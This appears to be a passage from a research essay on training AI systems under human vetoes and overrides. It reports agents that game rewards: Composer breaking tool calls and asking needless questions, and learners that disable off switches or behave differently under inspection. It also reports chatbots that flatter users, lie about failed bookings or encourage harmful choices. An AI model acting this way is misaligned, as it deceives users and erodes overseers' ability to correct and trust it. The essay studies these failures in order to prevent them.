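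Such a filter can also raise the model's recorded success rate while the model completes fewer tasks. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the model succeeds 90% of the time on 60 and 30% of the time on the other 40. If it attempts them all, it completes 66. If it breaks its tool calls on the harder 40, it completes 54, but the filter removes those 40 from the records, so the recorded success rate rises from 66% to 90%.

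Cursor's engineers fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to do online research, describes a similar fix. Its training setup at first returned an error message after each malformed call and let the model continue. A model with eight billion parameters coped with this, but after about 40 training steps one with four billion often produced so many malformed calls that training crashed. The revised setup ended the attempt at the first malformed call and counted it as a violation.

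In the second incident, Composer made too few edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. This behaviour is harder to recognise than a broken command because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. The reward never penalised asking too many questions, and without a correction the share of requests that led to an edit would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable.

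Keeping every record would not have prevented this, because the log already contained the questions and the reward didn't count them. The override rate wouldn't have revealed it either, since a user can't reject an edit that the model never makes. A designer has to decide how the reward should score an avoided decision, and could do so by having people read a random sample of the questions and judge whether each request was unclear.

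Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. The second incident supports this only partly, because users' responses were already part of the training and the engineers still needed separate monitoring to discover the problem.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even a complete log can't record what a proposal would have done if a person hadn't overridden it. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where "label" means the recorded outcome. In their bail example, a court only finds out whether a defendant would return for trial if the judge releases them, and judges don't release people at random.

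A model that learns from the released defendants therefore estimates outcomes for a narrower group than the court must judge. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), the court needs P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of outcome *Y* for a person with characteristics *X*. The model estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among people with those characteristics whom a judge decided to release. The two differ whenever judges notice something relevant that isn't in the data.

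*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes how D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made small loans. He could check whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer had granted and the software would have refused, but when an officer had refused a loan that the software would have granted, there was no repayment to check. So he could measure the benefit of stricter lending but not of more generous lending.

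In the 1,000-proposal log, the outcomes of the 184 overridden proposals are unknown. Suppose later events reveal all 46 errors among the accepted proposals, but nobody knows which overrides were necessary. The system acting alone would have been wrong 4.6% of the time if none were necessary, and 23% of the time if all were. The outcomes of the accepted proposals can't narrow this range.

Repeated retraining can make the gap permanent. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, using a simplified example of a lender. Every applicant would repay. One tenth belong to group A and the rest to group B. The lender's model has one adjustable number, and raising it increases group A's score by as much as it lowers group B's. With complete information, the best setting is zero, and the lender accepts everybody. But if the number starts slightly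 above zero, the lender accepts only group A. All of them repay, and retraining pushes the number to its maximum. Group B never gets a loan, and the lender's records contain no defaults.

The example is extreme because a model with one adjustable number can't give both groups a high score. A more flexible model could, but it would have no group B data to learn from.

### Keeping, reweighting and auditing

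The easiest remedy is to keep every rejected proposal, along with the situation it was made for, the decision that replaced it, and the date, which matters because the user's standards may change. The learner can then use rejected proposals as negative examples or compare them with their replacements, even though the outcomes of the rejected proposals remain unknown.

Valdrighi and colleagues show how to train on cases with unknown outcomes. For each refused applicant, the lender sets a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on the chance of repayment. Training uses the real outcome for accepted applicants and a pessimistic estimate within the limits for refused ones. For a simple linear model, one round of retraining then ends at a distance from the full-information result of at most

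(*R*/*γ*) × the average of (1 − *O*)(*u* − *l*),

where *O* is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a refused one, *R* is the largest size of the inputs, and *γ* measures how sharply the training error rises away from its minimum. Only refused applicants add to the possible error, and they add more when the lender knows less about them. In a simulated lending market, the method performed nearly as well as training with every outcome known. A lender who knows nothing has to set the limits at 0 and 1, which makes the guarantee weak.

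*Inverse probability weighting* instead gives more weight to approved cases of the kinds that people rarely approve. If people approve a quarter of the proposals of some kind, each approved one counts four times. In the invented log, the person approved 576 of the 600 easy proposals and 240 of the 400 hard ones, so each easy approval gets a weight of 1.04 and each hard one 1.67. The weights restore the true mix of easy and hard cases, but the estimated error rate rises only from 5.6% to 7.3%, far below the true 23%. The estimate stays too low because the person picked out the wrong proposals among the hard ones rather than overriding at random, and the label "hard" doesn't record how they could tell.

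Weighting also fails when nobody ever approves a certain kind of proposal, because there are no approved examples to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that where experts almost always make the same decision, training should treat that decision as correct, and use weights for the rest. They tried this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. It made little difference on the real data, because few refusals were that predictable, but it greatly improved the model on partly artificial data with many predictable refusals. Testing only on the investigated calls would have missed the improvement, because the ordinary model seemed to work well on those calls.

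But people can agree on a mistake. In Singh and colleagues' heart-failure example, most clinicians overrode a correct recommendation because they lacked confidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues limit their assumption to knowledgeable experts and leave shared biases to later research. A designer should therefore find out why people agree before assuming they are right.

Some roboticists reweight their data for a different purpose, to help the robot learn. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) gives extra weight to operators' interventions during training, because operators tend to step in at the most difficult points of a task. This worked better than other ways of learning from interventions, and better than training on an equal number of full demonstrations. Sirius, a method summarised in *UniIntervene++* (2026), treats a takeover as evidence of how much the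 person trusts the robot and reweights the robot's experience accordingly. Such weights deliberately make the data less typical, so the reweighted data shouldn't be used to estimate an error rate.

If several people supervise the same system, the more lenient ones can supply some of the missing outcomes, because they let through proposals that stricter colleagues would have stopped. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method called *contraction*. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar ones. To compare a model with the stricter judge, an analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 that the model rates as riskiest, and counts how many of the other 70 failed to return to court, which is known because all 70 were released. A lenient supervisor of a robot or a clinical program would be useful in the same way. Chen, Li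 and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when such differences between supervisors are enough to determine a model's error rate exactly and when they only limit it to a range.

Assigning cases at random makes the comparison stronger. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which some cases go to people who see the software's advice and others to people who don't. The trial can measure exactly how much the advice improves people's decisions, even though many outcomes are missing. It gives only a range for how well the software would decide alone, and that range widens with the share of cases that people refused but the software would have approved.

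An organisation can also deliberately collect some of the missing outcomes. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) analyses a decision-maker who learns an outcome only after accepting a case. The best strategy is to accept cases generously at first, because each acceptance provides information, and to become stricter as the records grow. Under a full veto, this would mean running some rejected proposals in a simulation, or letting them go ahead where a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse.

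None of these methods reveals the errors the person missed, so every project also needs an audit of a random sample. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on AI-labelled data, recommends sampling flagged and unflagged records separately within each type of case. The auditor must not see the outcome, because it could influence their judgement. For overrides, the auditor should also see the two actions in random order, without knowing which the person chose.

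Suppose an auditor draws 60 of the 240 approved hard proposals in the invented log and finds 10 errors. That suggests about 40 errors among all 240. With 160 overrides, the estimated catch rate in hard cases is 160/200, or 80%. Given sampling error, the true rate is probably between 73% and 89%. An auditor may therefore need only an hour or two to estimate roughly how well the veto works. Rare errors need larger samples. *Who Is the Regression About?* gives an example in which a trial audit of 400 records found only four missed cases, too few to draw a conclusion.

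### When it is right to leave overrides out

The invented person never overrode a good proposal, but real people often do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% performed better.

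*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says the study covered a US city from 2016 to 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. Among the people they released, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by unrelated events, and released fewer defendants after hearing that a stranger had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. The better judges didn't react this way, and they reported paying more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as drug use.

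A system that learned from all of these overrides would mostly learn mistakes, but it would lose what the best judges know if it ignored them all. The right filter therefore depends on each person's record, which requires outcomes from many decisions per person.

Doctors' overrides of medication warnings vary just as widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers approved 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug interaction warnings. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so it may not represent their colleagues. Still, software trained on all 496 would learn to withhold warnings that patients needed, including some about dangerous falls in blood pressure.

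A filter should look for evidence that an override was wrong, and disagreement with the system isn't enough. *Q-OIL* compared people's corrections with the robot's final policy and found that the actions differed, though both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The paper suggests that they often solved the task in different ways, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A filter that kept only overrides resembling the robot's own solution would have thrown out many good ones.

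Experiments in training language models show that the reason for leaving an example out also matters. Training usually stops an answer at a maximum length, and engineers have to decide what to do with the unfinished ones. *DAPO* (2025) argues that punishing them can confuse the model, since the reasoning may have been sound, and found that leaving them out helped. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of the model's answers initially reached the limit, and penalising them gave better results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which so many good answers reached the limit that dropping them left too little to learn from, and progress stopped. Raising the limit solved the problem. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that dropping only some unfinished answers, chosen by conditions such as the absence of repetition, was more stable than dropping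 all or none.

A team that filters overrides faces the same choice, although nobody supervised these runs by hand. Dropping an override because the clinician had no time during that visit is fairly safe if such overrides are rare and equally common for good and bad recommendations. If clinicians run out of time mostly with complicated patients, the filter removes hard cases, as the reviewer did in the invented log. If the system can cause an example to be excluded, as Composer did, that example should count against the system.

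Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, offer a more principled reason to concentrate on accepted advice. If a person rejects a recommendation, their own decision replaces it, so an error in the rejected recommendation doesn't affect the result. The system should therefore minimise

the average of *p*(accept | *x*) × the loss from its recommendation,

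where *x* is the situation. This gives little weight to errors in situations where the person usually rejects the advice, and the system can concentrate on situations where people follow it. Wolczynski and colleagues also charge the system for every recommendation that contradicts the person, because resolving a disagreement takes effort. In tests with simulated people, their method produced better team results than comparable ones that ignored how people respond to advice.

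The argument is sound as long as the person keeps using the veto in the same way. In the invented log, 46 errors took effect and the person stopped 184. If the goal is only to minimise the errors that take effect, there is little reason to fix the other 184, apart from the effort they cause the person. If the person later stops checking, errors like those will take effect too.

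## Whether a learner adapts to the override itself

When training takes account of how people respond, as Wolczynski and colleagues' method does, a system can improve its results by learning which action the person prefers, or only by learning to attract fewer overrides. Suppose a keyboard keeps changing "Anja" to "Anna" and the writer keeps changing it back. A keyboard that learns the preference leaves "Anja" alone, but one that learns only to attract fewer overrides might stop correcting names altogether, including misspelt ones. The override rate falls either way. Cursor's Composer agent similarly avoided risky edits by asking questions instead.

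A learner's tendency to avoid overrides matters more when the system can affect how closely the person checks. If every override reduces the learner's reward, that reward rises just as much when the person checks less as when the proposals get better. Some learning algorithms respond to overrides in this way and others don't take them into account, and the difference can be a single term in the update rule.

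### Keeping interruptions out of the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry and still considers the outdoor work more important.

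Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, rather than as an event in the world, like rain, that the robot should plan around. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if its choices eventually approach the best ones for a world in which nobody interrupts it again. Q-learning, which values each action by assuming the best available action will follow, has this property. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually took next, even when that action was an interruption, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the program draws that next action from the robot's own policy instead. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a similar result for an idealised agent that no computer could run, as a counterexample to the idea that a very capable system must resist shutdown.

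The guarantee requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, so the stop button must sometimes fail, which conflicts with a full veto. The button's reliability can rise towards 100% over time, but under one schedule in the proof, about 7% of presses would still do nothing after a million steps, which is too unreliable for a real stop button. If a person stops an action every time, the learner never observes what it would have led to, which is the missing-outcome problem again, and the theorem no longer applies to that action.

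Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes can introduce a bias of its own. They assume that the reward function is correct, so only the original task needs protecting.

### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to almost any way of changing a system's actions. They started from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of situations *s*, a set of actions *a*, the probability of each next situation, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor *γ* that makes later rewards count for less. The standard model assumes that whatever the policy selects is what happens. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function,

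P_A(*a* | *π*, *s*),

which gives the probability that *a* is the executed action in situation *s* when the system has policy *π*. If nobody intervenes, this is simply *π*(*a* | *s*), the probability that the policy selects *a*.

A full veto is a special case. Let *o*(*s*, *b*) be the chance that the person overrides proposal *b*, and *h*(*a* | *s*) the chance that they then choose *a*. Then

P_A(*a* | *π*, *s*) = *π*(*a* | *s*)[1 − *o*(*s*, *a*)] + *h*(*a* | *s*) × the sum over *b* of *π*(*b* | *s*)*o*(*s*, *b*).

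If the keyboard always proposes "Anna" and the writer restores "Anja" 80% of the time, the executed action is "Anja" 80% of the time and "Anna" the other 20%. The function can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor tests a system in simulation before deciding whether to let it act.

Three common training objectives lead to the same best policy when nobody modifies the learner's actions. Langlois and Everitt proved that these objectives can lead to different policies once somebody does.

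*Reward maximisation* searches for the policy with the highest average total reward, regardless of how that reward came about. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and favouring those that score well. Overrides change the total reward, so the resulting policy adapts to them.

*Bellman optimality*, the objective behind Q-learning, requires that

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × the average of max *Q*(*s*′, ·),

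where *s*′ is the next situation. The function P_A does not appear in this equation. An action's value depends on what follows when it is the executed action and the best action follows it each time, so the learner ends up with the same policy as if nobody had a veto.

The *policy-value* objective replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action. In the "virtual" version, that action comes from the learner's own policy, and overrides again make no difference. In the "empirical" version, it is the next executed action, so the learner accounts for overrides of later actions but not of the one it is choosing now. The empirical version doesn't always have a solution. Langlois and Everitt constructed a case in which every policy makes some other policy look better.

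The virtual version of Sarsa does not adapt to overrides, even though it learns the value of its own current policy, as Sarsa does. Earlier researchers had suspected that whether an algorithm learns this value determined whether it adapts to overrides.

### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route past a supervisor or a long one that nobody watches. The short route gives a reward of 10, but half the time the supervisor stops the robot halfway and it gets 0. The long route always gives a reward of 7. There is no discounting.

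The short route earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average and the long route earns 7, so a reward maximiser takes the long route. Q-learning values each action by what followed when it was executed. At the halfway point, "continue" led to 10 and "stop" led to 0. Q-learning values the short route by the better of these, 10, so it keeps choosing that route.

The next table shows the value of the short route under each objective, and what changes if the supervisor steps in at the start instead of halfway.

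| Objective | Supervisor stops the robot halfway | Supervisor stops the robot at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 5 | 5 |
| Bellman optimality (Q-learning) | 10 | 10 |
| Policy value, virtual | 10 | 10 |
| Policy value, empirical | 5 | 10 |

The robot takes the long route wherever the table shows 5. The empirical learner chooses differently across the columns because it takes an override into account only if the override comes after the choice.

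None of these values reflects why the supervisor steps in. Suppose she stops the robot when patients are crossing the corridor, and the robot can see them from the start. The best plan is to take the short route when the corridor is clear and the long one when it is busy, which gives an average reward of 8.5 and needs no overrides. A reward maximiser can find this plan if its description of the situation includes the patients. But if the supervisor goes home and training continues, it will learn to take the short route even when patients are crossing, because that route then always gives a reward of 10. A robot that had learned her preference would still take the long route when the corridor is busy.

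### What the experiments found

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small environment where a learner does a task either for real or in a simulation. The reward function has a flaw. Exploiting it earns 3 points instead of 2 in the real task, and 1 instead of 0 in the simulation. The supervisor runs the policy in the simulation first. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. One time in ten, the learner ends up in the version it did not choose.

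Each algorithm reached the same policy in all of its 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | 2.7 |

Doing the real task properly would have earned 1.8. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa did this at first because of how the program broke ties, but then learned worse behaviour. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose the task without oversight. The evolution strategy earned the most because it had adapted to the inspection, so its behaviour under inspection no longer showed how it would behave in the real task.

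Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are nevertheless the safer choice, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. Their argument is convincing for any system that people still supervise, since an engineer who sees an average of −2.6 will look for the cause but would take an average of 2.7 for success.

Langlois and Everitt also used two grid games from earlier work by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may halt the robot on its way to a goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch working, whereas Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable it. Some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. In the other game, the robot can drink whisky for a small reward, after which the program replaces 90% of its moves with random ones. Q-learning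 and Virtual Sarsa did badly in this game because they ignore changes to their actions, whether a supervisor or the whisky causes them. They drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms avoided it.

Neither paper settles what happens with policy gradient methods, which Cursor uses. Orseau and Armstrong left the question open. Langlois and Everitt included one such method, REINFORCE, in an extra test where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt note that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the others and leave the explanation to future work.

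Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that the training process is usually what adapts, since a policy that has stopped learning won't respond to a change in how people override it. A system retrained every few hours can therefore adapt much faster than one released once a year. They also question the diagrams that Langlois and Everitt use to infer a learner's incentives, because the same diagram can support different conclusions. They say such diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing everything except the learner's decisions stay independent of one another and of the learner. A supervisor who relaxes as the system improves breaks this condition. The theorems about Q-learning don't rely on the diagrams, but they assume a table with a separate score for every action in every situation, which no large neural network has.

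### What a learner misses by ignoring overrides

A learner that ignores overrides has no incentive to avoid them, but it also learns nothing from them. The Q-learning robot will keep proposing the short route, and the supervisor will keep having to stop it half the time. The robot can learn from overrides only if they enter its reward or its training examples, and then it may start adapting to the supervisor.

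This can happen by accident, because it depends on which field of the record the program uses. Suppose the program credits the outcome to the robot's proposal instead of the executed action. "Continue" then gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so its value falls to 5 and even Q-learning takes the long route, although nobody has added a penalty. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general case, in which a program replaces unsafe actions and each unsafe proposal behaves like an action whose results are the average of the possible replacements' results. The override becomes part of the world that the robot learns about, but Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the override depends on what the policy would do in the current situation, and not on the policy as a whole.

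The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting outcomes to the action that was executed, not the one proposed, because otherwise the program assigns outcomes to actions that never happened. It also warns that a policy trained behind a *safety filter*, a program that automatically replaces a robot's dangerous actions, may come to rely on the filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) explains why. Once the filter takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, and many different bad proposals may lead to the same replacement, so the learner gets little information about which change would have made the filter unnecessary.

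One remedy is to penalise the learner whenever the safety filter corrects its action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) scales the penalty with the size of the correction, so that a slight error is penalised less than a dangerous one. If the filter also runs during training, the best policy should never propose an action that needs correcting.

A policy that is never overridden is safe if the filter is perfect, but it may still be unsafe if the filter is a person, who can miss mistakes. Suppose a system can make either of two mistakes, and the person catches one 90% of the time and the other 10%. Training that penalises only overrides will push the system towards the mistake that the person rarely catches. If it switches entirely from the first mistake to the second, the override rate falls from 90% to 10%, while the share of mistakes that take effect rises from 10% to 90%.

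Rewards can also encourage a learner to seek overrides. The kitchen version of SPARC gave twice as much credit to an action the teacher chose as to one the teacher silently approved, so a learner that maximised its total reward would do best to propose actions the teacher would replace. SPARC avoided this because it gave none of the credit for the teacher's action to the replaced proposal or to any earlier step.

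A reasonable compromise for a system under a full veto, then, might be to learn a preference from each override, as Singh and colleagues propose, without penalizing the override itself or the choices that came before it. The keyboard would learn that "Anja" was better than "Anna" and gain nothing by steering the writer towards sentences without names. This doesn't help with mistakes that the person misses, and it gives up the main advantage of RLIF, which can learn from an operator who steers badly.

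### When obeying beats inferring

The person may also be wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should follow an order and when it should act on its own estimate of what the person wants. For example, a self-driving car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is driving too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident.

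In their model, the person knows how much each feature of an action matters and the robot has to work this out from orders. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes makes mistakes, with a probability proportional to

exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/*β*)

of ordering action *a*. When *β* is close to zero the person nearly always gives the best order, and when it is very large the orders are random.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if they always act the same, and always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. The first robot gains by averaging over many orders, so an occasional bad one has little influence. A more error-prone person leaves more room to improve on obedience, but the robot takes longer to learn from them. Eventually the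 robot obeys only the orders that are best for the person.

The result depends on the robot's model including everything the person cares about. Suppose three routes take five, seven and nine minutes, and the person orders the seven-minute one because it is quiet. If the robot's model contains only travel time, it will rank either the fastest or the slowest route best, depending on whether it thinks the person likes speed. No estimate of that preference can make the middle route best, so the robot will treat every such order as a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

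Milli and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of too many features, and they offer a test for missing ones. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation. For each order, it finds the preferences that make that order most likely and checks whether they would lead to the same action. With an adequate model, they nearly always do. If they often don't, the robot should keep obeying. The test's method of choosing the preferences that best fit the orders also gives the right actions when the robot misjudges how error-prone the person is, a robustness that the theoretically best robot lacks.

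Under a full veto, the person's choice takes effect whatever the robot has inferred, so the argument applies only to what the system proposes next time. Inference is then much less risky because, as long as the person is still checking, a wrong estimate leads to another override instead of a bad action. An engineer could run a similar test on the override log by counting the replacements that no setting of the preference model can explain. If there are many, copying the replacements is safer than trusting the model. However, the evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, and real people's mistakes are less regular than the formula assumes.

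### Language-model agents

In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) applied the modified-action model to chatbots that work in groups. They proved that language models trained on preferences with DPO or IPO, two common methods, are optimal only if their actions go through unmodified. They then trained an adviser in several ways and had it help groups of other language models with a logic puzzle. Each group saw four cards and had to decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the vowel and the odd number.

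In one condition, the groups could use the advice as they liked. In the other, the researchers told them to acknowledge it but not follow it. The table shows how often the groups found the correct solution.

| How the researchers trained the adviser | Free to use the advice | Told not to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| FAAF, which trains the adviser to prompt a rethink when members disagree | 48.5% | 52.6% |
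| Copying expert dialogues | 36.9% | 47.4% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 40.9% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred advice | 35.5% | 28.3% |

Nath and colleagues conclude that methods such as DPO and IPO deteriorate when collaborators modify their actions. The table doesn't support this, since groups with either kind of adviser solved the puzzle slightly more often when they didn't follow the advice. However, a score that gives partial credit fell for all six advisers, by 0.3 to 10.4 percentage points. FAAF did best in both conditions, so it probably gives better advice in general, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the theoretical problem matters in practice.

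Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, studied the model that receives the advice. They argue that standard training leaves it unable to tell good interventions from bad ones. Their method, ICR, penalises the model when the probability of its answer differs greatly from what it would have been if the prompt had included a statement that the suggestion could not help. On the card puzzle, ICR's accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the best alternative. On a task about working out the weights of blocks, it scored 14.06 against 9.56. A moderate penalty worked best, and one five times as strong favoured consistency too heavily for the model to do the task well.

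ICR stands for "Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer", but "interruptible" has a different meaning here than it does for Orseau and Armstrong's robot. The ICR model can reject a suggestion, whereas a system under a full veto can't reject an override. Training a model to resist bad suggestions is useful in a discussion among equals but would prepare it poorly for a supervisor who has the final say. Both studies used eight-billion-parameter models with other language models as partners, so they can't show how a model adapts to a person's veto.

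Interruptions can also cause errors even when a model isn't learning from them. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models can give wrong answers with high confidence when someone interrupts their reasoning or changes the information partway through.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. It also recommends making whoever controls the environment responsible for both stopping the agent and reversing its effects. This design protects the override mechanism whatever objective the agent learned from, but it can't prevent training from adapting the agent's proposals to what the supervisor tends to notice.

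## How behaviour drifts from what the user wants

Even a learner with no incentive to avoid overrides can *drift*, meaning its behaviour gradually moves away from what the user wants. This can happen under a full veto because people only stop proposals they recognise as wrong, and their judgement can worsen as the system drifts.

Imagine a program that drafts a manager's emails, which she can send, edit or discard. It could drift by three routes. She might approve flattering drafts because they read well, although her clients dislike them. She might accept a long draft when she would have written two lines on a blank page. Or, after a year of reading the program's drafts, she might have come to believe that emails ought to be long and flattering. Each route has its own sign:

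| Route | What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading approval | Approval measures something other than benefit | Approval rises while later outcomes stay flat or get worse |
| Anchoring | Seeing a proposal pulls the person's decision towards it | The person decides differently when the proposal is hidden |
| Moving standards | The person's idea of a good result shifts towards the system's | The person decides old cases differently than before, even with the proposal hidden |

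The override rate can't distinguish between these routes, because it can fall on all of them.

### Approval that doesn't measure benefit

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT chatbot. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

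For example, suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer −0.4 and users' ratings give it +0.6 (both numbers are invented). If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the total is −0.2, and training discourages flattery. If they make up half, the total is +0.1, and training encourages it.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns. The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. A team needs some measure that isn't part of the reward, like the editing rate that Cursor's engineers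 used to notice that Composer was asking too many questions.

Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's flattery, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is plausible, but OpenAI calls its fuller account an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

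In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings in a simulation. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

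In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation, and it encouraged them while giving everybody else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. A company that looked only at averages could miss this as well, because even if every reply to those users were harmful, the overall rate of harmful replies would be 2%. Designers should also check outcomes separately for different kinds of user.

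Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. The experiment shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic.

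Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later found a milder pattern among real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, they searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. They received fewer than usual where users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's value judgements or on the words it had written for them. Some users said they regretted sending its messages. People who rate conversations may not be typical, but these results suggest that users' approval is least reliable before they have seen the consequences.

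*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied when simulated shoppers rated the advice of a chatbot trained on their ratings. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £150 when £100 would have been enough scored 0.67. When shoppers rated the advice straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but pushed the average score below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed. When shoppers rated the advice after seeing how their purchase had turned out, training raised both satisfaction and the score.

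People with a full veto are like the shoppers who gave their ratings immediately, because they must approve an action before they see its result. The veto protects them only from bad actions that look bad beforehand.

### Decisions that lean towards the proposal

Psychologists call the pull of an initial suggestion *anchoring*. To measure it, researchers have to know what people decide when they see no suggestion.

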